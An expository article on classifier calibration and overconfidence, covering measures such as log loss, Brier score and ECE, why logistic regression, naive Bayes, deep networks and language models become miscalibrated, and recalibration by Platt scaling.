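# Overconfident classifiers, Gaussian process classifiers and the measurement of calibration

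## What does it mean for a classifier to be calibrated or overconfident?

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter classifies emails as junk or ordinary mail, and a diagnostic model classifies patients by whether they have a disease. Many classifiers also output a probability for each class, and people often act on that probability. A doctor may order an invasive test for a patient with a 60% risk and send a patient with a 3% risk home.

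*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes one such medical test. A logistic regression model (a weighted sum of measurements, converted to a number between 0 and 1) estimates the probability that a patient with stable chest pain has obstructive coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that feed the heart. Its developers fitted the weights to data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When researchers checked the model on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its estimates were too high on average. They were also too close to 0 and 1, which machine-learning researchers call overconfidence.

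### Calibration and overconfidence

Write f(X) for the probability of disease that the classifier gives to a patient with measurements X, and let Y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value of p,

P(Y=1 | f(X)=p) = p.

If a classifier is calibrated, three in ten of the patients it gives a risk of 0.3 should have the disease. Calibration applies to groups, so one patient's outcome cannot show that an estimate of 0.3 was wrong. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office's explanation that a dry day does not make a forecast of an 80% chance of rain wrong, but that over a long run of days with that forecast, rain should fall on about 80% of them.

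Overconfidence is a departure from calibration in a particular direction. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, define the calibration error at level p as

Δ(p) = p − P(Y=1 | f(X)=p).

For p above 0.5, the classifier is overconfident at p if Δ(p) is positive and underconfident if it is negative. If 80% of patients with a stated risk of 0.9 have the disease, then Δ(0.9) = 0.1, and the classifier is overconfident at 0.9. Below 0.5, the signs swap. If 20% of patients with a stated risk of 0.1 have the disease, the classifier is again overconfident, because it gave "no disease" a probability of 0.9 and was right only 80% of the time. Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts, which with two classes is the larger of p and 1 − p. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the frequency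 with which it is right, and it can be overconfident at one level and underconfident at another.

Confidence, the top probability a classifier assigns, can also be checked when there are many classes. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introductory article, gives the example of ten inputs that each have a top probability of 0.7. Seven right answers would match that confidence, and four would be too few. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this requirement is weaker than calibration of all the class probabilities. It ignores how the classifier divides the remaining 0.3 among the other classes, so a model can pass the check while those smaller probabilities are badly off.

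Medical statisticians often measure overconfidence with the calibration slope, the factor by which one must multiply the log-odds of the predicted risks, log(p/(1 − p)), to make them fit the outcomes. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the risks are too extreme. The coronary model had a slope of 0.63 in Innsbruck, so, leaving aside its general overestimation, a predicted risk of 0.9 corresponds to an observed frequency of about 0.8. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries and found slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37, though the confidence interval for the 0.85 just reached 1. At a slope of 0.37, a predicted risk of 0.9 corresponds to a frequency of about 0.69.

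### Accuracy and sharpness

A classifier's accuracy, the share of cases in which it predicts the true class, is largely separate from its calibration. Replacing every probability above 0.5 with 0.99 and every probability below 0.5 with 0.01 would leave each predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. But the classifier would then be severely overconfident unless it was almost never wrong.

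Good ranking does not guarantee calibration either. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated the risk. With the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many, despite its very slightly better ranking. (Overestimation here is not overconfidence. A man with a stated risk of 20% had a better than 80% chance of staying healthy, so the model's confidence in "no disease" was too low.) An overconfident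 classifier can also have a decent AUC. In *Differentiating Fat-Poor Angiomyolipoma from Renal Cell Carcinoma Using Contrast-Enhanced CT*, a classifier that tells a benign kidney tumour from cancer reached an AUC of 0.803 on patients from outside the development data, but its calibration slope was below 1, a sign of overconfidence.

A calibrated classifier can still be nearly useless. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts add no information beyond the overall frequency of rain. Statisticians call the overall frequency of a class its base rate. The forecasts lack sharpness, which is how far the stated probabilities are from the base rate.

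An umbrella example from *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) can be used to quantify this. Being caught in the rain without an umbrella is a loss of 3 units, and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 1. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with an umbrella and 3p without one, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 0.25. People who rely on the 30% forecaster therefore carry an umbrella every day and lose 0.7 units a day on average. Suppose a second forecaster, also calibrated, says 10% on half of the days and 50% on the other half. People who rely on her leave the umbrella at home on the 10% days, with an average loss of 0.3, and carry it on the 50% days, with an average loss of 0.5. Overall they lose 0.4 units a day on average, even though her forecasts are no better calibrated than the constant 30%.

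Researchers disagree about how useful calibration is by itself. Perdomo and Recht have argued that it helps communication, because it lets everyone interpret a number the same way, but that beyond this it "doesn't mean much". Höltgen replies that if two predictors separate the classes equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. That seems right, but models compared in practice seldom separate the classes equally well, and when they don't, calibration alone cannot determine which to use.

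### Four measures

Suppose that a test set holds N cases, that pᵢ is the stated probability of class 1 for case i, and that yᵢ is the outcome, 0 or 1. Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred:

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

The Brier score is the mean squared error between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so a "mean squared error" reported for a classifier's probabilities is this score:

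(1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

(Brier's original version of 1950 adds up the squared errors over all the classes, which with two classes makes it twice as large.)

To draw a reliability diagram, one sorts the cases into bins by stated probability and plots the observed frequency in each bin m, ȳₘ, against the average stated probability there, p̄ₘ. For a calibrated classifier the points lie close to the diagonal ȳₘ = p̄ₘ. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases nₘ in each bin:

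Σₘ (nₘ/N) |ȳₘ − p̄ₘ|.

Work on neural networks often uses the version for confidence, which replaces ȳₘ with the accuracy in each bin and p̄ₘ with the average confidence in that bin.

Suppose 100 patients all receive a risk of 0.9 and 80 of them have the disease. These predictions are overconfident, with a log loss of 0.545 (using natural logarithms), a Brier score of 0.17 and an ECE of 0.1. If the patients had all received a risk of 0.8, the values would have been 0.500, 0.16 and 0. A shared risk of 0.8 gives the lowest possible log loss and Brier score for these patients. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

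By definition, the ECE gives a perfect score of 0 to a forecaster who always states the base rate, even though those forecasts don't distinguish one case from another. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gets every day right with forecasts of 100% and 0%, and another says 50% each time. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 1/4.

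A bin that holds few forecasts can look miscalibrated by chance. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. In the bin from 40% to 49%, rain followed 8 of 15 forecasts, or 53%. With only 15 forecasts, chance alone often produces a gap of this size, so the apparent underestimation may not be real.

### Noise and lack of data

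A probability of 0.5 can express two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer 50%, as for the coin, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word. Researchers call uncertainty from randomness in the outcome aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic.

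In classification, aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy labels and from overlap between the classes, as when two patients have identical measurements but only one is ill. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on jointly calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, describes it as the uncertainty that someone who knew the true probabilities would still have. It depends on what is measured, since another blood test might distinguish the two patients. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the training data do not fully determine the true probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote an example about weather forecasts. A forecaster may have hardly any doubt about a figure of 50% for rain on one day, while her 20% for another day is only a rough guess from little data. The stated probability alone does not show how certain she is of it.

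Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate depends on where the data come from. Textbooks usually say simply that it shrinks. Young's construction has two types of input. Every training example is of type 0, with a label decided by a fair coin, while a hidden bit decides the label for type 1. A million more type 0 examples would not reduce the uncertainty about a type 1 input's label, but one labelled type 1 example would eliminate it. Similarly, if a diagnostic model's developers had data only on adults, more data on adults may not reduce the uncertainty about a child's diagnosis. Researchers call an input unlike the training data an out-of-distribution input.

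Lack of data can directly cause overconfidence. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) works through a minimal example in which someone has observed one case, which belonged to class 1, and wants the probability that the next case will too. The frequency of class 1 that best fits the observation is 1, so a method that keeps only the best fit gives a probability of 1 after a single observation. One can instead treat all frequencies between 0 and 1 as equally plausible at the start, weight each by how well it predicted the observation, and average them. If s out of N cases belonged to class 1, the average is (s + 1)/(N + 2), which is 2/3 here. This method pulls the estimate towards 0.5, so 2/3 is too low if every case really does belong to class 1. The pull weakens with more data, and after 100 cases, all in class 1, the estimate is 0.99.

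### One function or an average over many

Gaussian process classifiers are discriminative models, so it is misleading to call only their rivals "calibrated discriminative models", as people comparing the methods sometimes do. Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* explains the standard distinction. A generative classifier models the inputs and the classes together, p(x, y), and uses Bayes' rule to derive the probability of a class given the input. For the coronary test, it would describe what patients with the disease look like, what patients without it look like, and how common the disease is. A discriminative classifier models the probability of the class given the input, p(y | x), directly, or learns a direct map from inputs to classes. Ng and Jordan use naive Bayes as their example of a generative classifier and logistic regression as their example of a discriminative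 one. A Gaussian process classifier also models p(y | x) directly, so Kuss and Rasmussen's *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification* classes it as discriminative.

Logistic regression and Gaussian process classifiers differ mainly in how many functions contribute to a prediction. Logistic regression is normally used as a point-estimate classifier, which predicts with one fitted setting of the weights and ignores other settings that fit the data almost as well. To correct its probabilities, one can pass its scores through a map fitted on held-out data. This step is called recalibration, and the classifier and map together make up a recalibrated model. A Gaussian process classifier starts from a probability distribution over hidden functions and updates it with the training data. To get the predictive probability, Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification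 With Gaussian Processes*, squashed the value of the hidden function into a probability and averaged over the functions, weighting each by its plausibility after the update.

The single observation above has the same structure, with 1 as the point estimate and 2/3 as the average. With real inputs, the usual recalibration map depends only on the score, so it gives two patients with the same score the same corrected probability, even if one resembles thousands of training cases and the other resembles none. Averaging over functions can give them different probabilities, but whether these are good depends on the initial distribution over functions. In practice, does averaging over many functions give better calibrated probabilities than fitting one function and correcting its output? And what should we conclude when one model has the best log loss, another the best mean squared error and a third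 the best reliability diagram?

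## Why do common classifiers become overconfident?

Developers usually fit a classifier by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the training labels as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising log loss on the training data. In the earlier example with a single observed case, maximum likelihood gave a probability of 1. A classifier with many parameters can make a similar mistake even after thousands of observations, because there is little data per parameter. Other classifiers are overconfident for reasons that have little to do with the amount of data.

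### Separable data

A logistic regression with one measurement x and one weight w gives a patient the probability σ(wx) of having a disease, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function and wx is the log-odds of the disease, also called the logit. Suppose that ten ill patients all have x = 1 and ten healthy patients all have x = −1. The model then gives every patient's true class the probability σ(w), and the training log loss is log(1 + e^(−w)). This is 0.313 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10. The loss falls towards 0 as w grows but never reaches it, so there is no best weight. An algorithm that lowers the loss step by step will raise w for as long as it runs, and the predicted probabilities will approach 0 and 1.

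Ten ill patients out of ten don't justify that much certainty, because even if only 80% of patients with x = 1 had the disease, all ten patients in a sample would be ill about 11% of the time.

Data are linearly separable if some weighted sum of the measurements is above a threshold for every training case of class 1 and below it for every training case of class 0. Bai and colleagues summarise earlier work showing that, for logistic regression on such data, maximum likelihood has no solution and gradient descent, the usual step-by-step fitting method, makes the length of the weight vector grow without limit. A classifier with very large weights is close to a step function, so it is overconfident unless the measurements determine the class almost perfectly.

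One noisy measurement rarely separates two classes, but many measurements together often do. If each patient has at least as many measurements as there are patients, then, barring exact coincidences in the data, a weighted sum of the measurements can reproduce any set of labels, even coin tosses. A geneticist with 20,000 gene-activity measurements for each of 200 patients could fit a logistic regression perfectly to coin tosses. On new patients, the model's probabilities would mostly be close to 0 or 1, but it would be right about half the time.

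The standard remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. In the example with twenty patients, a penalty of 0.01w² gives a best weight of about 2.8, and the classifier then gives an ill patient a 0.94 probability of being ill. With a penalty of 0.1w², the probability is 0.76. Both are more reasonable than 1, but the strength of the penalty now largely determines the confidence, and we cannot tell from these twenty patients alone which strength is right.

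### Estimation error

Logistic regression can be overconfident even if the data are not separable and the model is exactly right. Bai and colleagues prove this for patients whose d measurements are independent standard normal variables and whose true probability of disease is σ(w*·x), where w* is the vector of true weights. Logistic regression fits weights ŵ to n of these patients by maximum likelihood, without regularization. In the limit where n and d both grow while d/n stays at a small fixed value, the calibration error Δ(p) is positive at every p between 0.5 and 1. It is approximately C·d/n, where C is a positive constant that depends on p and on the length of w*.

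The proof starts from an exact formula for the calibration error. All patients with a stated risk of p have the same fitted logit, ŵ·x = log(p/(1 − p)), but their true logits w*·x vary. Let θ be the angle between the fitted and the true weights, and write ‖w‖ for the length of a vector w. Among these patients, the true logits have a normal distribution with a mean of (‖w*‖ cos θ/‖ŵ‖) · log(p/(1 − p)) and a standard deviation of ‖w*‖ sin θ. Averaging their true probabilities gives

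Δ(p) = p − E[σ((‖w*‖ cos θ/‖ŵ‖) · log(p/(1 − p)) + ‖w*‖ sin θ · Z)],

where Z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over Z.

The formula shows two causes of overconfidence. First, the fitted weight vector is too long. Maximum likelihood fits some of the chance patterns in the sample, which makes the disease look more predictable than it is. In the extreme case of separable data, the length becomes infinite. Second, the fitted weight vector points in a slightly wrong direction, so some patients get high scores because of measurements that happened to go with the disease in the training data. On average, the true logits of these patients are closer to 0 than their fitted logits. The true logits also vary around their mean, which lowers the average probability further. Since σ flattens as it approaches 1, a true logit one unit above the mean raises the average less than one a unit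 below the mean lowers it.

For 2,000 patients, 100 measurements and true weights of length 1, the theory implies fitted weights that are roughly 18% too long and point about 26 degrees away from the true ones. A stated risk of 0.9 then corresponds to an actual frequency of about 0.83. Either error alone would give a frequency of about 0.87, so length and direction contribute about equally here.

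Bai and colleagues simulated this case and found that logistic regression was overconfident at all confidence levels. In further simulations they kept the 100 measurements, varied d/n from 0.01 to 0.25 and generated five data sets for each value. They didn't need a test set, because once the fitted weights are known, the formula gives the exact value of Δ(p). The overconfidence grew with d/n, and the average curves nearly matched the theoretical ones. Increasing the number of patients from 2,000 to 10,000 should shrink the gap at a stated risk of 0.9 from about 0.07 to about 0.013.

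The result matters much less for models with few measurements. If d stays fixed while n grows, classical statistical theory implies that the calibration error at a given level is about as likely to be negative as positive. The coronary model's slope of 0.63 in Innsbruck is therefore hard to explain by estimation error. The model was developed on 5,677 patients, so estimation error would produce such a low slope only if the model used hundreds of measurements per patient. Differences between the Innsbruck patients and the original ones are a more likely cause.

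The theorem also assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularization. Bai and colleagues tested the first assumption on five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using 25,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, and logistic regression was still overconfident. They expect regularization to reduce the calibration error in general, as long as it shortens the fitted weight vector without turning it too far from the true direction, but they note that the regularization strength that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration.

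They also constructed an exception by replacing the logistic function, in both the data and the model, with an S-shaped curve close to 1/2 + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π. This curve gets steeper just above z = 0, where the logistic function starts to flatten. The resulting classifier was underconfident, but only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. A more general theorem in the paper explains why the exception is so small. It shows that overconfidence occurs at every probability above 0.5 where the curve is flattening, and any curve that levels off at 1 has to flatten somewhere.

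### Double counting in naive Bayes

Collecting more data reduces estimation error but not the overconfidence of naive Bayes, which comes from a false assumption about the data. Statisticians call this problem misspecification.

Naive Bayes starts with the prior odds of class 1 and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue, which is the clue's frequency in class 1 divided by its frequency in class 0. This is correct if the clues are independent within each class. Suppose that half of all emails are junk and that the word "lottery" is four times as common in junk as in ordinary mail. An email that contains it has odds of 4 to 1 of being junk, which is a probability of 0.80. If "lottery", "winner" and "claim" always appear together, the second and third words add no information, so the right probability is still 0.80. But naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 three times and gets 64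 to 1, which is a probability of 0.985, and with ten such words it would get odds of about a million to one.

On the log-odds scale, the three words make the evidence look three times as strong as it is, so the calibration slope for these emails is 1/3. A larger training set would not change this, because the likelihood ratio of 4 for each word is already correct. The predicted class is the same at 0.80 and 0.985, which is one reason naive Bayes can be a decent spam filter even though its probabilities are poor. Logistic regression doesn't count the clue three times, because it fits the three weights jointly and only their sum has to match the observed frequency.

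Dependence between clues can also make naive Bayes underconfident, for instance when two symptoms are weak evidence separately but strong evidence together. Redundant clues seem to be more common. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared the probabilities predicted by many learning methods in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (2005), and found that naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

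### Methods that err in the other direction

In the same comparison, support vector machines and boosted trees had the opposite distortion, giving too few probabilities near 0 and 1. Random forests did too, to a lesser degree.

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. It outputs a score that is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, points out that such scores are abstract measures of confidence rather than probabilities. During training, a case adds to the loss only if its score is on the wrong side of the boundary or less than 1 unit into the right side. Raising a score from 1 to 3 therefore doesn't reduce the loss, and many cases end up with scores near 1 or −1. One simple way to turn scores into numbers between 0 and 1 is to rescale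 them linearly. If the most extreme scores are −4 and 4, a score of 1 becomes 0.625, even if 95% of the cases with that score belong to class 1.

Boosting combines many small decision trees and at each step gives extra weight to the cases that earlier trees misclassified. If the predicted probability is the weighted share of trees that vote for a class, it can reach 1 only if all the trees agree. They seldom do, because later trees are fitted mainly to difficult cases and often misclassify easy ones. Converting votes into probabilities this way therefore tends to make boosting underconfident. Many newer boosting programs minimise log loss and apply the logistic function to the sum of the trees' outputs. If they run for too many rounds, they can become overconfident in the same way as logistic regression on separable data.

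A random forest averages the predictions of trees grown on different random samples of the training data. Suppose every patient with certain measurements has the disease. The forest predicts a probability of 1 only if every tree does. If the randomness leads one tree in ten to predict "no disease", the forest predicts 0.9, and the other trees can't compensate by predicting more than 1. Averaging pulls predictions away from the extremes even when the extremes are right, as it did when it gave 2/3 after one observation.

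### Deep networks

A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of adjustable weights. The last layer produces one logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. According to Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, the small networks of 2005 were usually well calibrated on two-class problems.

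Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that this was no longer true of the larger networks that had replaced them. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet misclassified 45% of the test images, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. The ResNet misclassified only 28%, but it was much too confident and had an ECE of 16.5%. Bai and colleagues cite another network from the study, a Wide ResNet with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. Its ECE was 15.0%, equal to the difference between the two. This can happen only if the gaps between confidence and accuracy in different bins don't cancel, so the network was overconfident at practically every level of confidence.

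Much of this looks like the problem of separable data. A large network can classify nearly all of its training images correctly, and afterwards it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points to the form of the labels, which give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, so the loss always favours a higher probability for the true class. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) describes the growth of confidence with a formula. If the logit of the predicted class is ahead of the logit of class j by Δⱼ, the confidence is

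1/(1 + Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ)).

If a softmax classifier has 100 classes and the largest logit exceeds each of the others by 7, its confidence is 0.92. Doubling all the logits raises the confidence to 0.9999 without changing the predicted class. On separable data, training can keep widening the gaps between logits after the network has stopped making errors on the training set.

Guo and colleagues saw the consequences when they trained a 110-layer ResNet. After they reduced the step size at the 250th pass through the data, the log loss on test images first fell and then rose. Meanwhile, the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was getting better at choosing the class, but its probabilities were getting worse. The loss can rise while the error falls because additional confidence lowers the loss only slightly on correct predictions but raises it a lot on wrong ones. With two classes, raising the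 confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss on a correct prediction from 0.11 to 0.01 but increases the loss on a wrong one from 2.3 to 4.6.

Guo and colleagues also varied the design of the networks. Deeper and wider networks had higher calibration errors, and so did networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier. Weight decay, a form of regularization, reduced the calibration error, and increasing it past the strength that gave the best accuracy reduced the error further. They say that they cannot claim causality for any of these factors, but the result for weight decay fits well with the explanation that growing logits cause overconfidence.

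*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) tracks the calibration error of networks throughout training on CIFAR-10 and finds that it rises and falls with the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss increases as the weights move away from their current values. The paper also reports that Muon, a recent training algorithm, produces unusually large leads on the training images. The calibration error on those images is nearly zero, but the network is severely overconfident on new ones. A network that classifies every training image correctly with a confidence of almost 1 is almost perfectly calibrated on the training set, so a low calibration error there is little evidence that the network is well calibrated on new images.

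Deep networks are still often overconfident, but we can no longer assume that large image classifiers are. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and another design without convolutional layers. Most models were slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs and became more so on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones.

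Size explained only part of the differences. Within most families of models, the larger ones were more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated. Of two Vision Transformers, for example, the larger had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, and the smaller had 19.4% and 0.010. At the same accuracy, though, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than ResNets. The amount of training data explained little. After temperature scaling had removed its average over- or underconfidence, one ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 whether the first stage of its training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture itself is important, but they didn't isolate the feature responsible.

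One model family in the study was strongly underconfident, and it was the only one whose developers had used label smoothing. This technique lowers the target for the true class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and divides the rest among all the classes. A network that reproduces these targets will have a confidence of about 0.9 even for images it always classifies correctly.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found underconfidence in three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. EVA02-Large, a still newer network, may have a larger error. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.26 for it on ImageNet. Its accuracy there is about 90% and confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence could account for at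 most about 0.10 of the ECE, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

When Hekler and colleagues tested the newer networks on corrupted photographs, accuracy fell, but so did the ECE. They explain that corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which here offset the networks' initial underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues had noticed the same effect in the family with label smoothing and warned against reading it as better calibration. Such a model's underconfidence happens to offset the effect of a certain amount of corruption.

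The pattern didn't carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained several of the networks on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retina images. On corrupted skin images, the calibration error of ConvNeXt and BEiT rose along with the classification error, as it does in older networks. Hekler and colleagues therefore attribute the behaviour on ImageNet to the networks' training, especially the huge number of similar images it included, though they did not test the possible causes separately. A network that was cautious on ImageNet may therefore not be cautious after a hospital retrains it on a few thousand scans.

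Ordinary training on modest data sets still leads to large calibration errors. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, trained a 50-layer ResNet with plain log loss. Its ECE was 6.0% on CIFAR-100 and 21.7% on a version in which some classes have far fewer images than others, while accuracy fell from 74% to 48%. The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but one would expect overconfidence when many classes have few examples.

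Language models are also trained to minimise log loss in their first stage of training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question many times, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that training should already have found any simple change that would lower the loss on new text. For example, if a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence was 70%, it could lower that loss by reducing its confidence on those questions.

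The same argument does not hold for image classifiers, probably in part because it is about loss on new data. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text. The ResNet in Guo and colleagues' experiment went through the same images hundreds of times, and its training loss kept falling after its test loss had begun to rise.

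Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a language model to give answers that earn a high reward, systematically destroyed the model's calibration. A simple case suggests one reason. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and only right answers earn a reward, the model earns the most on average by always giving that answer. Its confidence, measured by how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, is then 100%, though the answer has only a 70% chance of being right.

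One can also ask a model how confident it is. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested general-purpose models on questions about medical images. All were overconfident on every data set, and the larger models were no better. Results are more mixed for the newest models. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares models' average stated confidence with their accuracy at telling real portraits from generated ones. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, and Llama 4 Maverick was the worst, with a confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. These are averages over all portraits, so a gap near zero can hide overconfidence at some confidence levels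 and underconfidence at others.

### Inputs far from the training data

Classifiers can also be overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs, which don't resemble the training cases, because of the shape of the function they use. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of neural networks approaches certainty along almost every straight line leading away from the origin of the input space.

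The theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, every logit is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, each with one linear formula for the logits.

As β grows from 0 to infinity, the point βx moves outwards from the origin along the ray through the input x. The ray can pass through each convex region only once, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. In that region the logit of class k is β(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed, so class k leads class j by β(vₖ − vⱼ)·x plus a constant. For the class with the largest vₖ·x, this lead grows without limit over every other class, and its probability approaches 1. The proof requires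 that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes are exactly tied.

The probability approaches 1 quickly as the input moves away from the origin. Suppose a two-class classifier has a logit of 2 at some input, the whole ray from the origin through that input lies in one region, and the constants are zero. The probability at this input is 0.88. Ten times further out, the logit is 20 and the probability differs from 1 by about two in a billion. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same number, only moves the point of near-certainty further out. Logistic regression is the simplest example, because a single region covers the whole space. If a nurse enters a blood value in the wrong unit, making it ten times too high, a logistic model can report near-certainty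 about a patient when its prediction should be very uncertain.

High confidence far from the data is sometimes right. If a disease becomes steadily more likely as a measurement rises, a patient with an exceptionally high value may well be almost certain to have it. But we can't confirm from the training data that the trend continues at such values, and the network's confidence grows at the same rate either way.

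Hein and colleagues prove a contrasting theorem about radial basis function networks. In these networks, each training input x₁, ..., x_N contributes to the logits according to its distance from the new input:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

The numbers αₖₗ are weights, and γ determines how quickly the contributions fade. Far from all training inputs every term is close to 0, so all the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. The theorem gives the distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let A be the largest value of Σₗ |αᵣₗ − αₖₗ| over all pairs of classes r and k. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

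r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)), where r on the left is the distance.

With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.5. Any input further than that from all the training data gets a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. This network is uncertain far from the data because its formula includes the distance to the data, unlike the formula for a ReLU network's logits.

The theorem about ReLU networks requires an unbounded input space, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it doesn't directly apply to image classifiers. Hein and colleagues note that the idea behind it can still be used to find inputs that a network classifies with high confidence. For images, they propose making half of each training batch noise images and adding a loss term that penalises high confidence on these images and on the most confidently classified images near them. This lowered the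 networks' confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections, while the error on the original task stayed about the same.

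## What can recalibration repair, and what can it not?

Recalibration corrects a trained classifier's output without changing the classifier. Before training, a developer sets aside some labelled cases. After training, she runs the classifier on them and fits a map from its scores to probabilities. She then applies this map to the classifier's scores on new cases. She has to use held-out cases because a network that has memorised its training labels is almost perfectly calibrated on the training data, so a map fitted to that data would change almost nothing.

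### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed one of the simplest maps in 1999, to get probabilities from support vector machines. Platt scaling turns a score z into

q = σ(az + b).

This is a logistic regression with the score as its only input. Its two parameters, a and b, take the values that minimise log loss on the held-out cases. The first stretches or shrinks the scores, and the second shifts them all by the same amount. Silva Filho and colleagues note that if the scores are normally distributed within each class, with the same variance in both, Bayes' rule gives exactly this formula.

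If z is the log-odds of a predicted risk, a is the calibration slope that medical statisticians report. For the coronary model in Innsbruck, a would be 0.63, and b would correct the general overestimation. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the practice of multiplying log-odds by a fitted number back to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

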